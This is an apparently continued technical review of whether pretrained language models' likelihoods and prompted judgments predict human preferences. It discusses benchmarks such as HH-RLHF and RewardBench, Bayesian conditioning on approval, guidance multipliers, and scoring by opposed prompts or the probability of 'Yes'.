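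HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm are the closest tests of whether likelihoods encode human preferences, because people compared the answers directly. The base models were at or barely above chance when answers were ranked by average log-likelihood. A sample of 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of about 3 points, so none of the models differed clearly from chance on HH-RLHF. All of them did worse than chance when answers were ranked by total log-likelihood, as expected, because longer answers tend to have lower totals and people tend to prefer longer answers.

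The Stanford Human Preferences dataset counts one Reddit reply as preferred to another if it was posted later but received more votes. By the average, the base models ranked 56–58% of pairs correctly in the training sample, but only 41–45% in the test sample. GPT-2 shows the same gap, and it cannot have memorised the training labels because OpenAI released it in 2019, three years before the dataset appeared. The two samples must contain different kinds of pairs. Accuracy by the total was also 11 or 12 points lower in the test sample, which would fit a larger difference in length between preferred and rejected replies there. A researcher who saw only the training sample could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about likelihood from one who saw only the test sample.

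Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several base models to imitate the preferred answers, but ranking accuracy barely rose. They do not find this surprising, because such training never shows a model which of two answers is worse.

In an often-repeated negative result, *Aligning Generative Language Models with Human Values* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported that GPT-2 could "hardly choose the proper option" when its choice was taken to be the option with the lower language-modelling loss, meaning the more probable one. In all three examples printed in the paper, the rejected option had the lower loss. One example is the question of which London station a person would use in real life to get to Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books. The loss was 0.105 for "King's Cross Station" and 0.204 for the preferred answer, which explains that Hogwarts is fictional. We would expect this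 if likelihood follows how often people write something, since the station and the school are often mentioned together on the web.

The result is weak as a measurement of pretrained models, though. Three selected examples cannot establish a ranking accuracy. The researchers had also fine-tuned this GPT-2 on the dataset, and their main comparison includes a GPT-2 trained on all the available data, which would teach it to imitate bad answers as well as good ones. One label is also debatable. For a kitchen fire, the preferred answer is to call the emergency services, and the rejected one is to cover the flames with a metal lid, which is sensible advice if a pan is burning.

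### Why the results differ

Li's largest base model ranked nearly three-quarters of its pairs correctly, while similar-sized models scored close to chance on HH-RLHF. This difference is most likely due to how the pairs were made.

*RewardBench* is meant to contain pairs in which one answer is better for a factual or otherwise clear reason, so that a good reward model would choose it every time. The core collection has 2,985 pairs. About a third pair a correct computer program with a buggy one, and another 15% pair a reference solution to a mathematics problem with a model's incorrect one. Some of the chat pairs match answers rated 10 out of 10 with answers rated 1. Li used more pairs than the core collection contains, so the proportions may have differed, but the types of pair are the same.

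The code pairs are an especially favourable test for likelihood. A program and its buggy counterpart usually share nearly all their text, so the effects of length, style and the number of possible paraphrases largely cancel, and the difference in score comes mostly from the bug. The experiment by Ivanova and colleagues had the same advantage because it scored the same sentence after two different contexts. But the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair came from related Anthropic models and can differ in length, tone and content at once, while the difference in quality may be slight.

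Reward models trained on human preferences show the same contrast. On RewardBench, the best model scored 96.9% on ordinary chat and 97.3% on reasoning, but only 74.3% on a group of older preference datasets that includes HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences. None of the twenty leading open models exceeded 75.3% on that group. Human votes are therefore hard to predict even with training. If about 75% is the practical limit, a model that scores 52% has captured only a small part of what a trained model can learn.

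*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measures the effect of close pairs while keeping the models and prompts the same. The study collected 25 ratings for each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and compared them with perplexity-based scores from 56 models. The Spearman correlations between the models' score differences and the human ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.46, but fell to between 0.15 and 0.33 on the 60% of pairs that raters considered most alike. Some of this fall is automatic, because any score does worse when the differences it has to detect are smaller, but someone choosing between two competent drafts also faces small differences.

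The synthetic dataset in the table from Chen and colleagues, which pairs model-written answers and does not rely on human votes, supports the same conclusion. Base models reached 82–94% on it by the average, far above their results on human votes. Size also mattered much more, with Llama 2 7B beating GPT-2 by 12 points on the synthetic pairs, compared with 1 to 4 points on the datasets of human votes. A larger model may be better at recognising a mistake or a garbled answer without being much better at predicting which of two acceptable answers a person will prefer.

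Length normalisation explains little of the gap between the two studies. It accounts for most of the below-chance results on HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm, but Li used the length-normalised average, and the models that Chen and colleagues tested were still near 50% on both datasets when scored that way.

Newer training could account for some of the difference. Qwen2.5 is more recent than Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and its developers may have included more text resembling good answers in its pretraining data. Neither study tested both generations on the same pairs, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the dataset. *Artificial Hivemind* gives some reason to doubt that newer models are generally better at this. The correlation was 0.42 for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and 0.38 for the later Qwen3-8B. However, both models had been post-trained, and the trend among base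 models may differ.

The *Artificial Hivemind* correlations also suggest that likelihood scores from tuned models can predict human ratings fairly well. If the differences in score and rating follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, correlations of 0.31 to 0.46 correspond to ranking accuracies of about 60% to 65%. On the same pairs, the best of six trained reward models had a correlation of 0.40, and GPT-4o, asked to judge the answers, had at most 0.24. So trained judges are not always better than likelihood on open-ended requests, where there may be no error to detect. The likelihood results cannot be credited to pretraining, because developers had already tuned the models.

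Contamination is harder to rule out. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 after RewardBench was public, and many of the benchmark's programs and mathematics problems had been online for longer. A model trained on a reference solution would give it a high probability even if it could not tell good solutions from bad ones in general. The rise in accuracy with model size does not rule out contamination, because larger models also memorise more. A researcher could test for memorisation by writing new pairs after the model's training data ends, or by renaming the variables and changing the numbers in old ones. Contamination is unlikely to explain the result on the synthetic dataset, where GPT-2 reached 81.5% despite being older than the models that wrote such answers.

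The two studies support the raw-likelihood claim for pairs in which one answer contains a clear error. But base models' likelihoods showed almost no relation to ordinary human choices between two plausible answers. Testing Qwen2.5's base models on HH-RLHF, or Llama 2 on RewardBench, would show how much of the gap between these results is due to the models.

### Preferences in a model's internal representations

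A pretrained model may contain latent knowledge of human preferences even where its likelihoods rank answers badly. Some researchers have looked for such knowledge in a model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while processing a text.

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used part of the ETHICS dataset in which crowdworkers ranked short scenarios by how pleasant they would be. One pair compares eating an apple that looks sweet but turns out to be sour with eating a Tide pod, a capsule of laundry detergent. The paper used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 to turn each scenario into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.

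They then applied principal component analysis, which uses no labels and finds the directions along which embeddings vary most. They used the crowdworkers' rankings only at the last step, to learn which end of the leading direction meant "more pleasant" and where to set the threshold. This direction ranked 73.9% of test pairs correctly, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large, an older language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the whole training set. With 300 directions instead of one, the best accuracy was 81.84%.

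The single-direction result is striking because, with little fitting, a direction that explains much of the variation among the scenarios also tracks how much people would enjoy them. But the choice of scenarios helped. Crowdworkers wrote them to differ in pleasantness, and the dataset's creators removed those on which people substantially disagreed, so pleasantness was likely to be a major source of variation. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that selecting the data is itself a form of supervision. The 300-direction version relies more directly on labels, since it uses about 14,000 training pairs to fit a weight for each direction, which in effect makes it a small reward model attached to a frozen network.

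Two further problems limit what this result can show about pretrained language models. OpenAI built text-embedding-ada-002 to produce embeddings, which involves training beyond next-token prediction. The experiment also did not measure likelihoods on the same pairs, so it does not show that the representations contain information absent from the likelihoods. A direct comparison would use one base model and one set of preference pairs. It would rank the answers by log-probability, then fit a simple classifier to the model's activations for the same answers. If the classifier did much better than the likelihood score on new pairs, the activations would contain usable information that is not available from the score.

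The task is also easier than judging a chatbot's answers. Almost everyone would rather eat a sour apple than detergent, but preferences between two explanations of malaria depend on accuracy, clarity and tone.

### Checking for length, style and subset effects

A ranking accuracy above 50% can come from a simpler property that correlates with human choices, and length is the first to check. In the test sample of Stanford Human Preferences, ranking by total likelihood got only about 24% of pairs right. Choosing the less probable answer would therefore have been right about 76% of the time, probably because the less probable answer is usually longer. Every test should report the accuracy of always choosing the longer answer on the same pairs, since a likelihood score that cannot beat this rule is of little practical use.

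Restricting the test to pairs of nearly equal length is a simple way to reduce the problem, but it discards data. A logistic regression keeps all the pairs:

log-odds that people prefer A = a × [score(A) − score(B)] + b × [length(A) − length(B)]

The researcher estimates a and b from labelled pairs, leaving the language model unchanged. If a is clearly positive, the score carries information beyond length. If a is close to zero, length explains the score's apparent success. The comparison should use new pairs, because a second variable always improves the fit to the pairs used for estimation.

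Style is harder to measure. One control is to score both answers again with the prompt removed or replaced by an unrelated one. Relevance to the original question can't affect these new scores, so if accuracy hardly changes, the original score mostly reflects general features of the writing, such as polish or familiar phrases. This control matters most when different kinds of author wrote the two answers. For example, in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the preferred solution is a human-written reference and the rejected one comes from a model, so a score could be accurate just because it is higher for human writing.

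The highest-scoring answers can also reveal a bias that an average would hide. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how reward models and Google's Gemma models ranked single tokens as replies. The log-probabilities were "messier" than the reward scores, with words such as "The" and "A" high on many lists. These words are probable because many longer replies begin with them, but nobody would prefer them as complete answers. "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" ranked near the top for the base models, but not for the instruction-tuned or reward models. The comparison was informal and involved no human ratings of the tokens.

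Refusals show why results should be broken down by subset. In some RewardBench pairs, the correct choice is a refusal over a harmful answer. In others, it is a helpful answer to a harmless question that contains an alarming word, such as how to "kill" a computer process. A score that always favoured compliance would fail the first kind and pass the second. One trained reward model, UltraRM-13b, came close to this, correctly ranking 18% of the pairs about dangerous requests and 94.8% of those in which the model should answer. Its safety average of 54.3% is close to chance, even though it strongly and consistently favours compliance. Base-model likelihoods could easily have a similar bias, since ordinary web text contains few polite refusals.

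The mix of subsets can also change the overall result, even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a score ranks 85% of code pairs and 55% of safety pairs correctly. Its overall accuracy is 75% if two-thirds of the pairs are about code, and 65% if two-thirds are about safety. Each subset's weight should reflect how often that kind of question will come up in use.

Breaking results down leaves fewer pairs in each group, which widens the margins of error. RewardBench's easiest set of chat pairs has only 28, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±26 points. The harmful-answer test in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* has 799 pairs, or roughly 100 per subject. That is enough to confirm that its model favoured harmless answers more reliably on financial questions than on relationships, but too few to rank subjects that differ by only a few points. With 23 subsets and 95% intervals, about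 one interval will probably miss the true value by chance, so a surprising result in a single small subset should be repeated on new pairs.

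## What conditioning on approval does to the probabilities

Base models' raw likelihoods barely predicted which of two plausible answers people would choose. The conditional claim could still be true, because it concerns the probability of an answer given that a person would approve of it. Bayes' rule relates this probability to the raw likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats fitting a language model to human preferences as a Bayesian update, in which the pretrained model is the prior and information about what people want is the evidence.

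### Bayes' rule for approved answers

With G again standing for approval, P(G | x, y) is the chance that a person approves of a particular answer y to the prompt x. P(G | x) is the average of that chance over all the answers the model might give, weighted by their probabilities. Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIn*, write Bayes' rule for such an event as

P(y | x, G) = P(y | x) × P(G | x, y) / P(G | x)

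Taking logarithms and moving the base model's term to the left gives

log P(y | x, G) − log P(y | x) = log P(G | x, y) − log P(G | x)

Conditioning therefore raises the probability of answers whose chance of approval is above the average for the prompt, and lowers the rest. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the last term is identical and cancels:

log( P(A | x, G) / P(B | x, G) ) − log( P(A | x) / P(B | x) ) = log( P(G | x, A) / P(G | x, B) )

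Conditioning on approval changes the difference between two answers' log-probabilities by the log of the ratio of their approval probabilities. P(G | x) cancels out, so we don't have to sum over every possible answer to compute it exactly.

Suppose a base model gives the CDC's explanation of malaria (A) a probability of 0.01 and "I don't know what malaria is" (B) a probability of 0.03. A real paragraph would have a far smaller probability, but only the ratio matters. Suppose also that people would approve of A with probability 0.8 and of B with probability 0.2. Before conditioning, the log-odds of A over B are log(0.01/0.03), or −1.10. Conditioning on approval multiplies each probability by its chance of approval, which gives 0.008 and 0.006 before rescaling, so the log-odds become +0.29. A is now more likely than B, and the log-odds have risen by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

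The conditioned probabilities still depend on how likely each answer was before conditioning. If B had started at 0.09, its product would have been 0.018, well above A's 0.008, even though people are four times as likely to approve of A. The change would still have been 1.39, so it is a better preference signal than the conditioned probability.

Pandey and colleagues connect approval to pairwise choices by using the approval probabilities as the strengths in the Bradley–Terry model:

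P(A preferred to B) = P(G | x, A) / (P(G | x, A) + P(G | x, B))

In the example, this predicts that 80% of people choose A. The same formula would predict 25% from the base probabilities and 57% from the conditioned ones. Under the formula, the log of the approval ratio also equals the difference between the two answers' rewards, up to a constant scale. Pandey and colleagues started from a model already fine-tuned on example answers, so their experiments don't test pretraining alone, but the algebra holds for any starting model.

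However, approval probabilities can understate how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Two answers with approval probabilities of 0.98 and 0.90 differ by only 0.09 nats, so the formula predicts a 52–48 split even if nearly everyone who saw both would pick the first. A demanding standard such as "an expert would call this excellent" can separate good answers more than a lenient one such as "a person would find this acceptable", which will hardly separate them.

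Scoring by the change also corrects much of the distortion that length and frequency cause in raw likelihood, because the same tokens appear in both terms. It has the same form as the PMI correction of Holtzman and colleagues, with approval in place of the question. But it works only with total log-probabilities, not per-token averages. Suppose the average chance of approval for the prompt is 0.1. Conditioning then raises A's total by log 8, or 2.08, and B's by log 2, or 0.69. If A has 50 tokens and B has 7, the gains per token are 0.04 and 0.10, so averaging would rank B, the worse answer, first.

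### Keeping only the approved answers

The simplest kind of conditioning treats approval as a yes-or-no matter. Let S be the set of approved answers. Hard restriction keeps the answers in S, discards the others, and rescales what remains:

P(y | x, S) = P(y | x) / P(S | x) if y is in S, and 0 otherwise

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with five possible answers, whose probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are valid, and their probabilities sum to 0.5. Restricting the distribution to valid answers therefore doubles those three probabilities to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and sets the other two, which had been the highest, to zero.

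Restriction to S removes bad answers but leaves the relative probabilities of the good ones unchanged. The second answer was 2.2 times as probable as the first before restriction, and it still is afterwards. Every answer in S has an approval probability of one, so in the identity above the log of the ratio between any two approval probabilities is zero.

Conditioning on approval doesn't change the relative probabilities of approved answers, which Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, regard as an advantage. If a model considers "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times as likely as the same sentence about Africa, and both satisfy the constraint, the ratio remains 100 and the model's knowledge is intact. The same property is a limitation for ranking by preference, because a dull but common approved answer still ranks above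 an excellent but rare one.

The KL divergence of the restricted distribution from the base model is −log P(S | x), because every approved answer gains exactly that much log-probability. If approved answers have a total probability of 0.05, the divergence is 3.0 nats. Kim and colleagues measured some harder constraints. Only one in 435 short texts from the base model Gemma-2B contained the string "amazing", so requiring it gives a divergence of 6.1 nats.

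No other way of avoiding the discarded answers costs less. For any distribution q that gives probability only to answers in S, Kim and colleagues show that

KL(q ‖ base) = KL(q ‖ restricted) − log P(S | x)

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when q is the restricted distribution. In Dymetman's example, the restricted distribution diverges from the original by 0.69 nats, while always giving the first answer would raise the divergence to 2.30. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (2024) uses the same result to define the smallest change that stops a model from producing unwanted text.

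Hard restriction suits tasks in which an answer is either right or wrong. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, used it to define the target for training a theorem-proving model. The target excludes incorrect proofs and preserves the relative probabilities of correct ones. Human approval usually comes in degrees, so someone has to choose a cut-off. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues accepted a story only if an automatic scorer gave its last sentence a positivity score above 0.98. They therefore discarded a story at 0.97 and counted stories at 0.981 and 0.999 as equally good.

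### Strengthening the condition

In the malaria example, conditioning only just reversed the order. Raising the approval term to a power γ makes the condition stronger:

P_γ(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) × P(G | x, y)^γ

The log-odds of A over B are then −1.10 + 1.39γ. Setting γ = 0 gives the base model's log-odds, and γ = 1 gives the log-odds under ordinary conditioning.

| γ | Log-odds of A over B | A's share of the probability of A and B |
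|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.10 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 84% |
| 3 | 3.06 | 96% |

If each judge approves independently with the same probability, a whole-number γ corresponds to conditioning on approval from γ judges, so γ = 3 means that three judges all approve. As γ rises further, the probability moves to the answers with the highest chance of approval, even if they were rare in the base model. A larger γ also amplifies errors in the approval estimates, so the result depends more on their accuracy.

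If approval is yes or no, strengthening the condition shifts probability from invalid answers to valid ones until only valid answers remain in the limit. Dymetman multiplies the probability of each valid answer by exp(1/β), leaves the invalid ones unchanged, and rescales. In the five-answer example, valid answers have 73% of the probability at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.2. Dymetman proves that the distribution approaches the original one restricted to valid answers as β goes to zero. The valid answers keep their relative probabilities because they all have the same multiplier.

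A researcher can strengthen the condition without ever computing P(G | x, y). By Bayes' rule, the approval probability is proportional to P(y | x, G) / P(y | x), so the strengthened score is, up to a constant for the prompt,

log P(y | x) + γ × ( log P(y | x, G) − log P(y | x) )

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applies this formula to language models, with any prompt as the condition. The technique came from image generators. It needs only two runs of the same frozen model, one with the condition and one without.

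Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, tested the effect on OPT-6.7B, a base model. They gave it the openings of negative film reviews and tried to get positive continuations. A classifier judged 14.1% of the continuations positive when the model was given only the opening, and 36.5% when a sentence announcing a very positive text came first (γ = 1). Doubling the effect of that sentence raised the share to 62.4%. Turning positive reviews negative worked about as well. Without doubling, the sentence shifted the base model's probabilities in the right direction, but too little to overcome the opening.

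But the continuations became less fluent. Their perplexity under GPT-3 rose from 49.6 with no added sentence to 50.9 with the sentence and 67.1 with its effect doubled. Pei and colleagues warn that multipliers above about 2.5 tend to produce degenerate text. For example, suppose a nonsensical token has a probability of one in a million without the condition and one in ten thousand with it. At γ = 3, its weight is 0.000001 × 100³, or 1, which is higher than the weight of a sensible token that has a probability of 0.3 in both cases. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore excludes any token that is too improbable under the ordinary conditioned prompt. The paper acknowledges that this departs from the probabilistic interpretation but reports that it works well in practice.

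### Whose approval the model predicts

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways conditioning can fail. The target distribution may not capture what people want, or the method may approximate that distribution badly. Defining G as "a person would approve" is enough to write down the conditional distribution, but it doesn't specify which person, or how a model could have learned what that person approves of.

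In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue that we can condition a pretrained model only on observations that could have entered its training data, not directly on facts about the world. They compare the data to the view from a camera. A good predictor infers whatever hidden circumstances best explain an observation, so if its data comes only from cameras, asking it for a future with happy people may produce one in which people merely look happy on camera. Even a web address attached to an article is an observation that someone could have faked.

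A note that an answer received 500 upvotes is evidence about the forum, its members and the kind of post they reward. Suppose a user would approve of a correct answer with probability 0.8 and of a popular misconception with probability 0.2, but the members of a forum where most people hold the misconception would approve with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. Conditioning on the forum's approval changes the log-odds of the correct answer over the misconception by log(0.3/0.6), or −0.69. The calculation is correct, but it lowers the odds of the answer the user wants because the model has simulated other people's approval.

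Describing the intended audience in the prompt may narrow this gap, but it introduces another because the description can imply much more than approval. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that treats alignment as conditioning, counts prompting as conditioning by definition. This is true of the prompt's exact words, but a phrase such as "highly rated answer" may also suggest a long answer, a certain website or a formal style. In that case, the change in log-probability measures how well an answer fits all of these associations, including approval.

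Kim and colleagues could measure such a distortion because a computer could check their condition. They obtained the true conditional distribution by sampling from Gemma-2B and keeping only texts that contained the string "amazing". They then prompted the model to include the string and again kept only the texts that had it. The prompted texts were much more alike, scoring 0.156 on a measure of shared five-word sequences, against 0.032 for the true distribution. They also tended to have "amazing" near the start, while in the true distribution it appeared fairly evenly throughout. Approval is a much vaguer condition than the presence of a word, so prompting for it could easily distort the distribution more.

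An instruction may even shift a base model's probabilities in the wrong direction. When Pei and colleagues prefixed ordinary prompts with an instruction not to write toxic text, the average toxicity score of OPT-6.7B's continuations rose from 0.152 to 0.200. A likely reason is that web passages mentioning threats and profanity often come just before examples of them. When the researchers instead used a sentence announcing toxic text and reversed its effect by setting the multiplier to −1, the score fell to 0.134. The probabilities therefore contained usable information about toxicity, even though the plain instruction failed to reduce it.

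Ranking answers by their conditioned probability also requires the approval probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that people approve of about 80% of the answers to which the model assigns a probability of 0.8. Suppose the model's estimates for the two malaria answers were 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. The change would shrink from 1.39 to 0.20, and the conditioned log-odds would be −0.90, so the non-answer would still come first. The change would still have the correct sign, because ranking by the change only requires the approval probabilities to be in the right order.

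### Two routes to the same number

Each side of the identity gives a way to estimate how much approval favours one answer over another. Scoring each answer with and without an approving context and taking the difference tests the conditional claim. Putting the answer in the prompt and scoring the probability of approval uses the kind of knowledge that the latent-knowledge claim describes.

The first route is sensitive to small shifts in token probabilities. If an approving context raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01 nats for reasons unrelated to quality, a 200-token answer gains 2 nats, more than the entire effect in the malaria example. The second route may need the probability of only one token, such as "yes", but the result depends on how the researcher words the question.

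Both routes would give the same number if all of a model's probabilities came from one consistent joint distribution. Next-token training doesn't guarantee this, because the two calculations use different texts. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested the agreement on models that had only been pretrained, in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* In one example, the model completes "My favourite author is" with William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the statement "I prefer reading social observers." They used the statement's probability after each name to calculate how much it should change the log-odds of the two authors, and compared this with the actual change. They repeated this for 6,460 combinations of names, evidence and context.

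The table gives their results for the largest model listed from each of five families. A slope of 1 would mean the actual changes were as large as Bayes' rule requires.

| Model | Same direction | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion parameters | 67.9% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 73.7% | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 74.7% | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Falcon 3, 10 billion | 74.3% | 0.69 | 0.35 |
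| Qwen 2.5, 15 billion | 75.8% | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The two calculations were correlated, more strongly in larger models. But they gave opposite directions in roughly a quarter of cases, and the actual changes were too small. If approval behaved like the evidence in this experiment, even the best slope, 0.48, would reduce the change in the malaria example from 1.39 to 0.67. That would leave the log-odds at −0.43, so the order would not reverse. A power of about 2 would make up for that slope on average, but it could not correct changes in the wrong direction. Imran and colleagues did not test approval itself, and they could not fully explain the shortfall, which was greater when the evidence was less probable.

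Asking a newer, instruction-tuned model for approval probabilities does not remove the inconsistency. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three such models for the probabilities of related events, such as different ranges of a film's future rating. They first asked about each event in a separate conversation, which is like asking for approval probabilities one answer at a time. The answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked about all the events in one conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

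Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models could update probabilities correctly from explicit evidence. Without written reasoning, five models departed substantially from Bayes' rule. Three of them could also reason before answering, which brought them close to the exact result on problems with a simple formula. Reasoning changes what the researcher is measuring, though, because the final probability then depends on the generated text and not just on the likelihoods of the original answers.

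## Using prompts to extract an approval score

A researcher can get an approval score from a frozen model in two ways. One is to write the prompt so that it calls for an approved answer, then measure how likely the model finds the candidate answer. The other is to include the answer in the prompt and measure the likelihood of an approving judgment. The two are equivalent in theory by Bayes' rule, but in practice they use different prompts and fail in different ways, and researchers have mostly tested them on different models.

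### Scoring an answer under opposed prompts

The most direct version of the first route scores an answer with and without an approving prompt. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, compare an approving prompt with a disapproving one instead. For harmlessness, one prompt labels the assistant's turn "law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive response" and the other labels it "illegal, unethical, toxic response". For helpfulness, the labels announce a helpful or an unhelpful response. The model scores each answer under both prompts, which gives four log-probabilities:

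score(A, B) = [log p(A | x, good) − log p(A | x, bad)] − [log p(B | x, good) − log p(B | x, bad)]

A positive score favours A. Suppose a long answer A has a log-probability of −60 under the good prompt and −64 under the bad one, while a short answer B has −20 and −19. Raw likelihood favours B by 40 nats or more under either prompt, but the score is 4 − (−1) = 5, which favours A.

If the two prompts acted exactly like conditioning on approval and on disapproval, the score would equal the difference between the two answers' log-odds of approval. Log-odds separate good answers better than the log of the approval probability does. Answers with approval probabilities of 0.98 and 0.90 differ by 1.69 nats in log-odds, compared with 0.09 nats in log probability.

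Liu and colleagues justify the score token by token. In their example, a user writes that they hate their teacher, and the reply so far is "That is". Continuing with "good" would make the reply worse, so that word should be more probable under the bad prompt, while "not" should be more probable under the good one. They assume that, for some pair of prompts, the difference in each token's log-probability matches the amount by which that token improves the answer. Summing these differences then gives the answer's reward, minus a term that depends only on the question and cancels when two answers are compared. The argument depends almost entirely on this assumption, which fails if the prompts differ in anything besides the quality of interest, such as formality or expected length.

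Liu and colleagues used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters that had been instruction-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. The experiments therefore did not test base models, though the models had not yet been trained on preference pairs. They compared the approval score with AI feedback, in which a model reads both answers and writes which is better. The table gives each method's agreement with human choices on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers to mostly risky questions, and on pairs the model had generated itself.

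| Method | Original pairs | Self-generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed prompts, Llama 2 7B | 51.0% | 79.4% |
| AI feedback, Llama 2 7B | 52.2% | 56.8% |
| Opposed prompts, Llama 2 13B | 53.6% | 80.4% |
| AI feedback, Llama 2 13B | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| AI feedback, Llama 2 70B | 62.3% | 66.2% |
| AI feedback, GPT-4 | 85.2% | 87.4% |

The 7-billion-parameter model with opposed prompts was more accurate on self-generated pairs than a model ten times its size that output its choice as text. But the smaller model did no better than chance on the original pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest that answers from other sources differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to find prompts that isolate one quality.

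The design of the test could also explain the high agreement with people. In each self-generated pair, the model wrote one answer under the good prompt and the other under the bad prompt, and the score then compared each answer's likelihood under opposed prompts again. For answers drawn under the good prompt, the average of log p(A | x, good) − log p(A | x, bad) is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. For answers drawn under the bad prompt, the average is the negative of a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. The score therefore tends to identify which prompt produced which answer, whatever the prompts are about, and would do the same with prompts asking for British and American spelling. If the good prompt usually produces the better answer, this alone could yield high agreement, so the comparison needs a baseline that always picks the answer written under the good prompt.

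This is probably only part of the explanation. When the model wrote both answers under the same prompt, GPT-4 was still more likely to prefer an answer the higher that answer's score was. The score therefore seems to partly reflect quality, at least for a model's own text. That would make it more useful for choosing between drafts from one model than for comparing answers from different authors.

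The score is a poor estimate of the odds that one answer is preferred to another. Taken literally, a score of 30 nats would mean odds of about ten trillion to one, but on PKU-SafeRLHF questions, GPT-4 preferred the answer from the good prompt in only 80% of pairs with scores above 30. It did so in 35% of pairs with scores between 0 and 10. In both ranges, the rest were ties or losses.

The steps so far leave the model's weights unchanged, but Liu and colleagues then train the model with a variant of DPO. The score, limited to between −40 and 40, sets the margin by which the model should favor the preferred answer. The trained model's successes reflect the whole procedure, so they are weak evidence about the score. In a comparison that isolates the score's effect, a model trained with the score won 30% of the time and lost 17% against one trained without it. Generating the answer pairs under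 opposed prompts mattered more. A model trained on those pairs won 53% of the time and lost 24% against one trained on pairs from a single prompt.

### The probability of "Yes"

The second route asks for a verdict on each answer. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, show the model a question and one answer, ask whether the answer is good, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token:

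score(y) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

This score does not depend directly on the answer's length or paraphrases. Its log-odds are the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", so it is a special case of a reward read from logits.

In one example, the task is to write a Python function that returns the n-th Fibonacci number. The correct function gets a score of 0.67, and a version with an extra line that wrongly returns 2 for the second number in the sequence gets 0.35. These scores rank the functions correctly but understate how strongly people would prefer the correct one. The log-odds differ by 1.33, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 79% chance of choosing the correct function, while nearly any programmer would choose it every time.

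Garg and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench. Eight instruction-tuned models averaged between 59.9% and 78.1% accuracy across chat, code, mathematics and safety. When the researchers asked the same models for a score out of five instead, the averages fell to between 17% and 50%. Whole-number scores often tie, which counts as an error, whereas the probability of "Yes" can differ slightly between two answers. With GPT-4o mini, the "Yes" score averaged 82.6%, close to the 80.9% it achieved by reading both answers and picking one. On mathematics, however, direct comparison was much more accurate than the "Yes" score, at 73.4% against 59.5%.

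The results for base models are more relevant to pretraining. Garg and colleagues list these separately for each of RewardBench's 23 subsets. The table averages them as the paper does for tuned models, first within each category and then across the four categories.

| Base model | Chat | Code | Mathematics | Safety | Average | Tuned version's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.7% | 50.5% | 23.5% | 59.5% | 47.0% | 71.5% |
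| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.3% | 61.6% | 98.2% | 52.2% | 66.3% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.5% | 54.4% | 77.2% | 62.5% | 61.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.0% | 68.7% | 98.0% | 54.6% | 67.6% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.2% | 81.3% | 24.6% | 59.3% | 53.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.8% | 85.8% | 68.5% | 85.1% | 75.0% | 77.7% |

Five of the six base models scored within five points of chance on chat. Asking a base model a plain question about a chat answer therefore worked about as badly as raw likelihood did on human votes. Some models did better on code, where the untuned Qwen2.5 7B slightly outperformed its tuned version, which scored 83.1%.

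The mathematics column is hard to interpret as a measure of mathematical ability. The two smallest Llama models scored 23.5% and 98.2%. The model that scored 23.5% favored the wrong solution in most pairs, so it distinguished between the solutions as consistently as a model that scored 76.5% would. It may have distinguished them by style, since only the correct solutions in these pairs are human-written. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that uses subtle errors and varies the style of the answers, all six base models scored between 45% and 53% on mathematics, which supports this interpretation.

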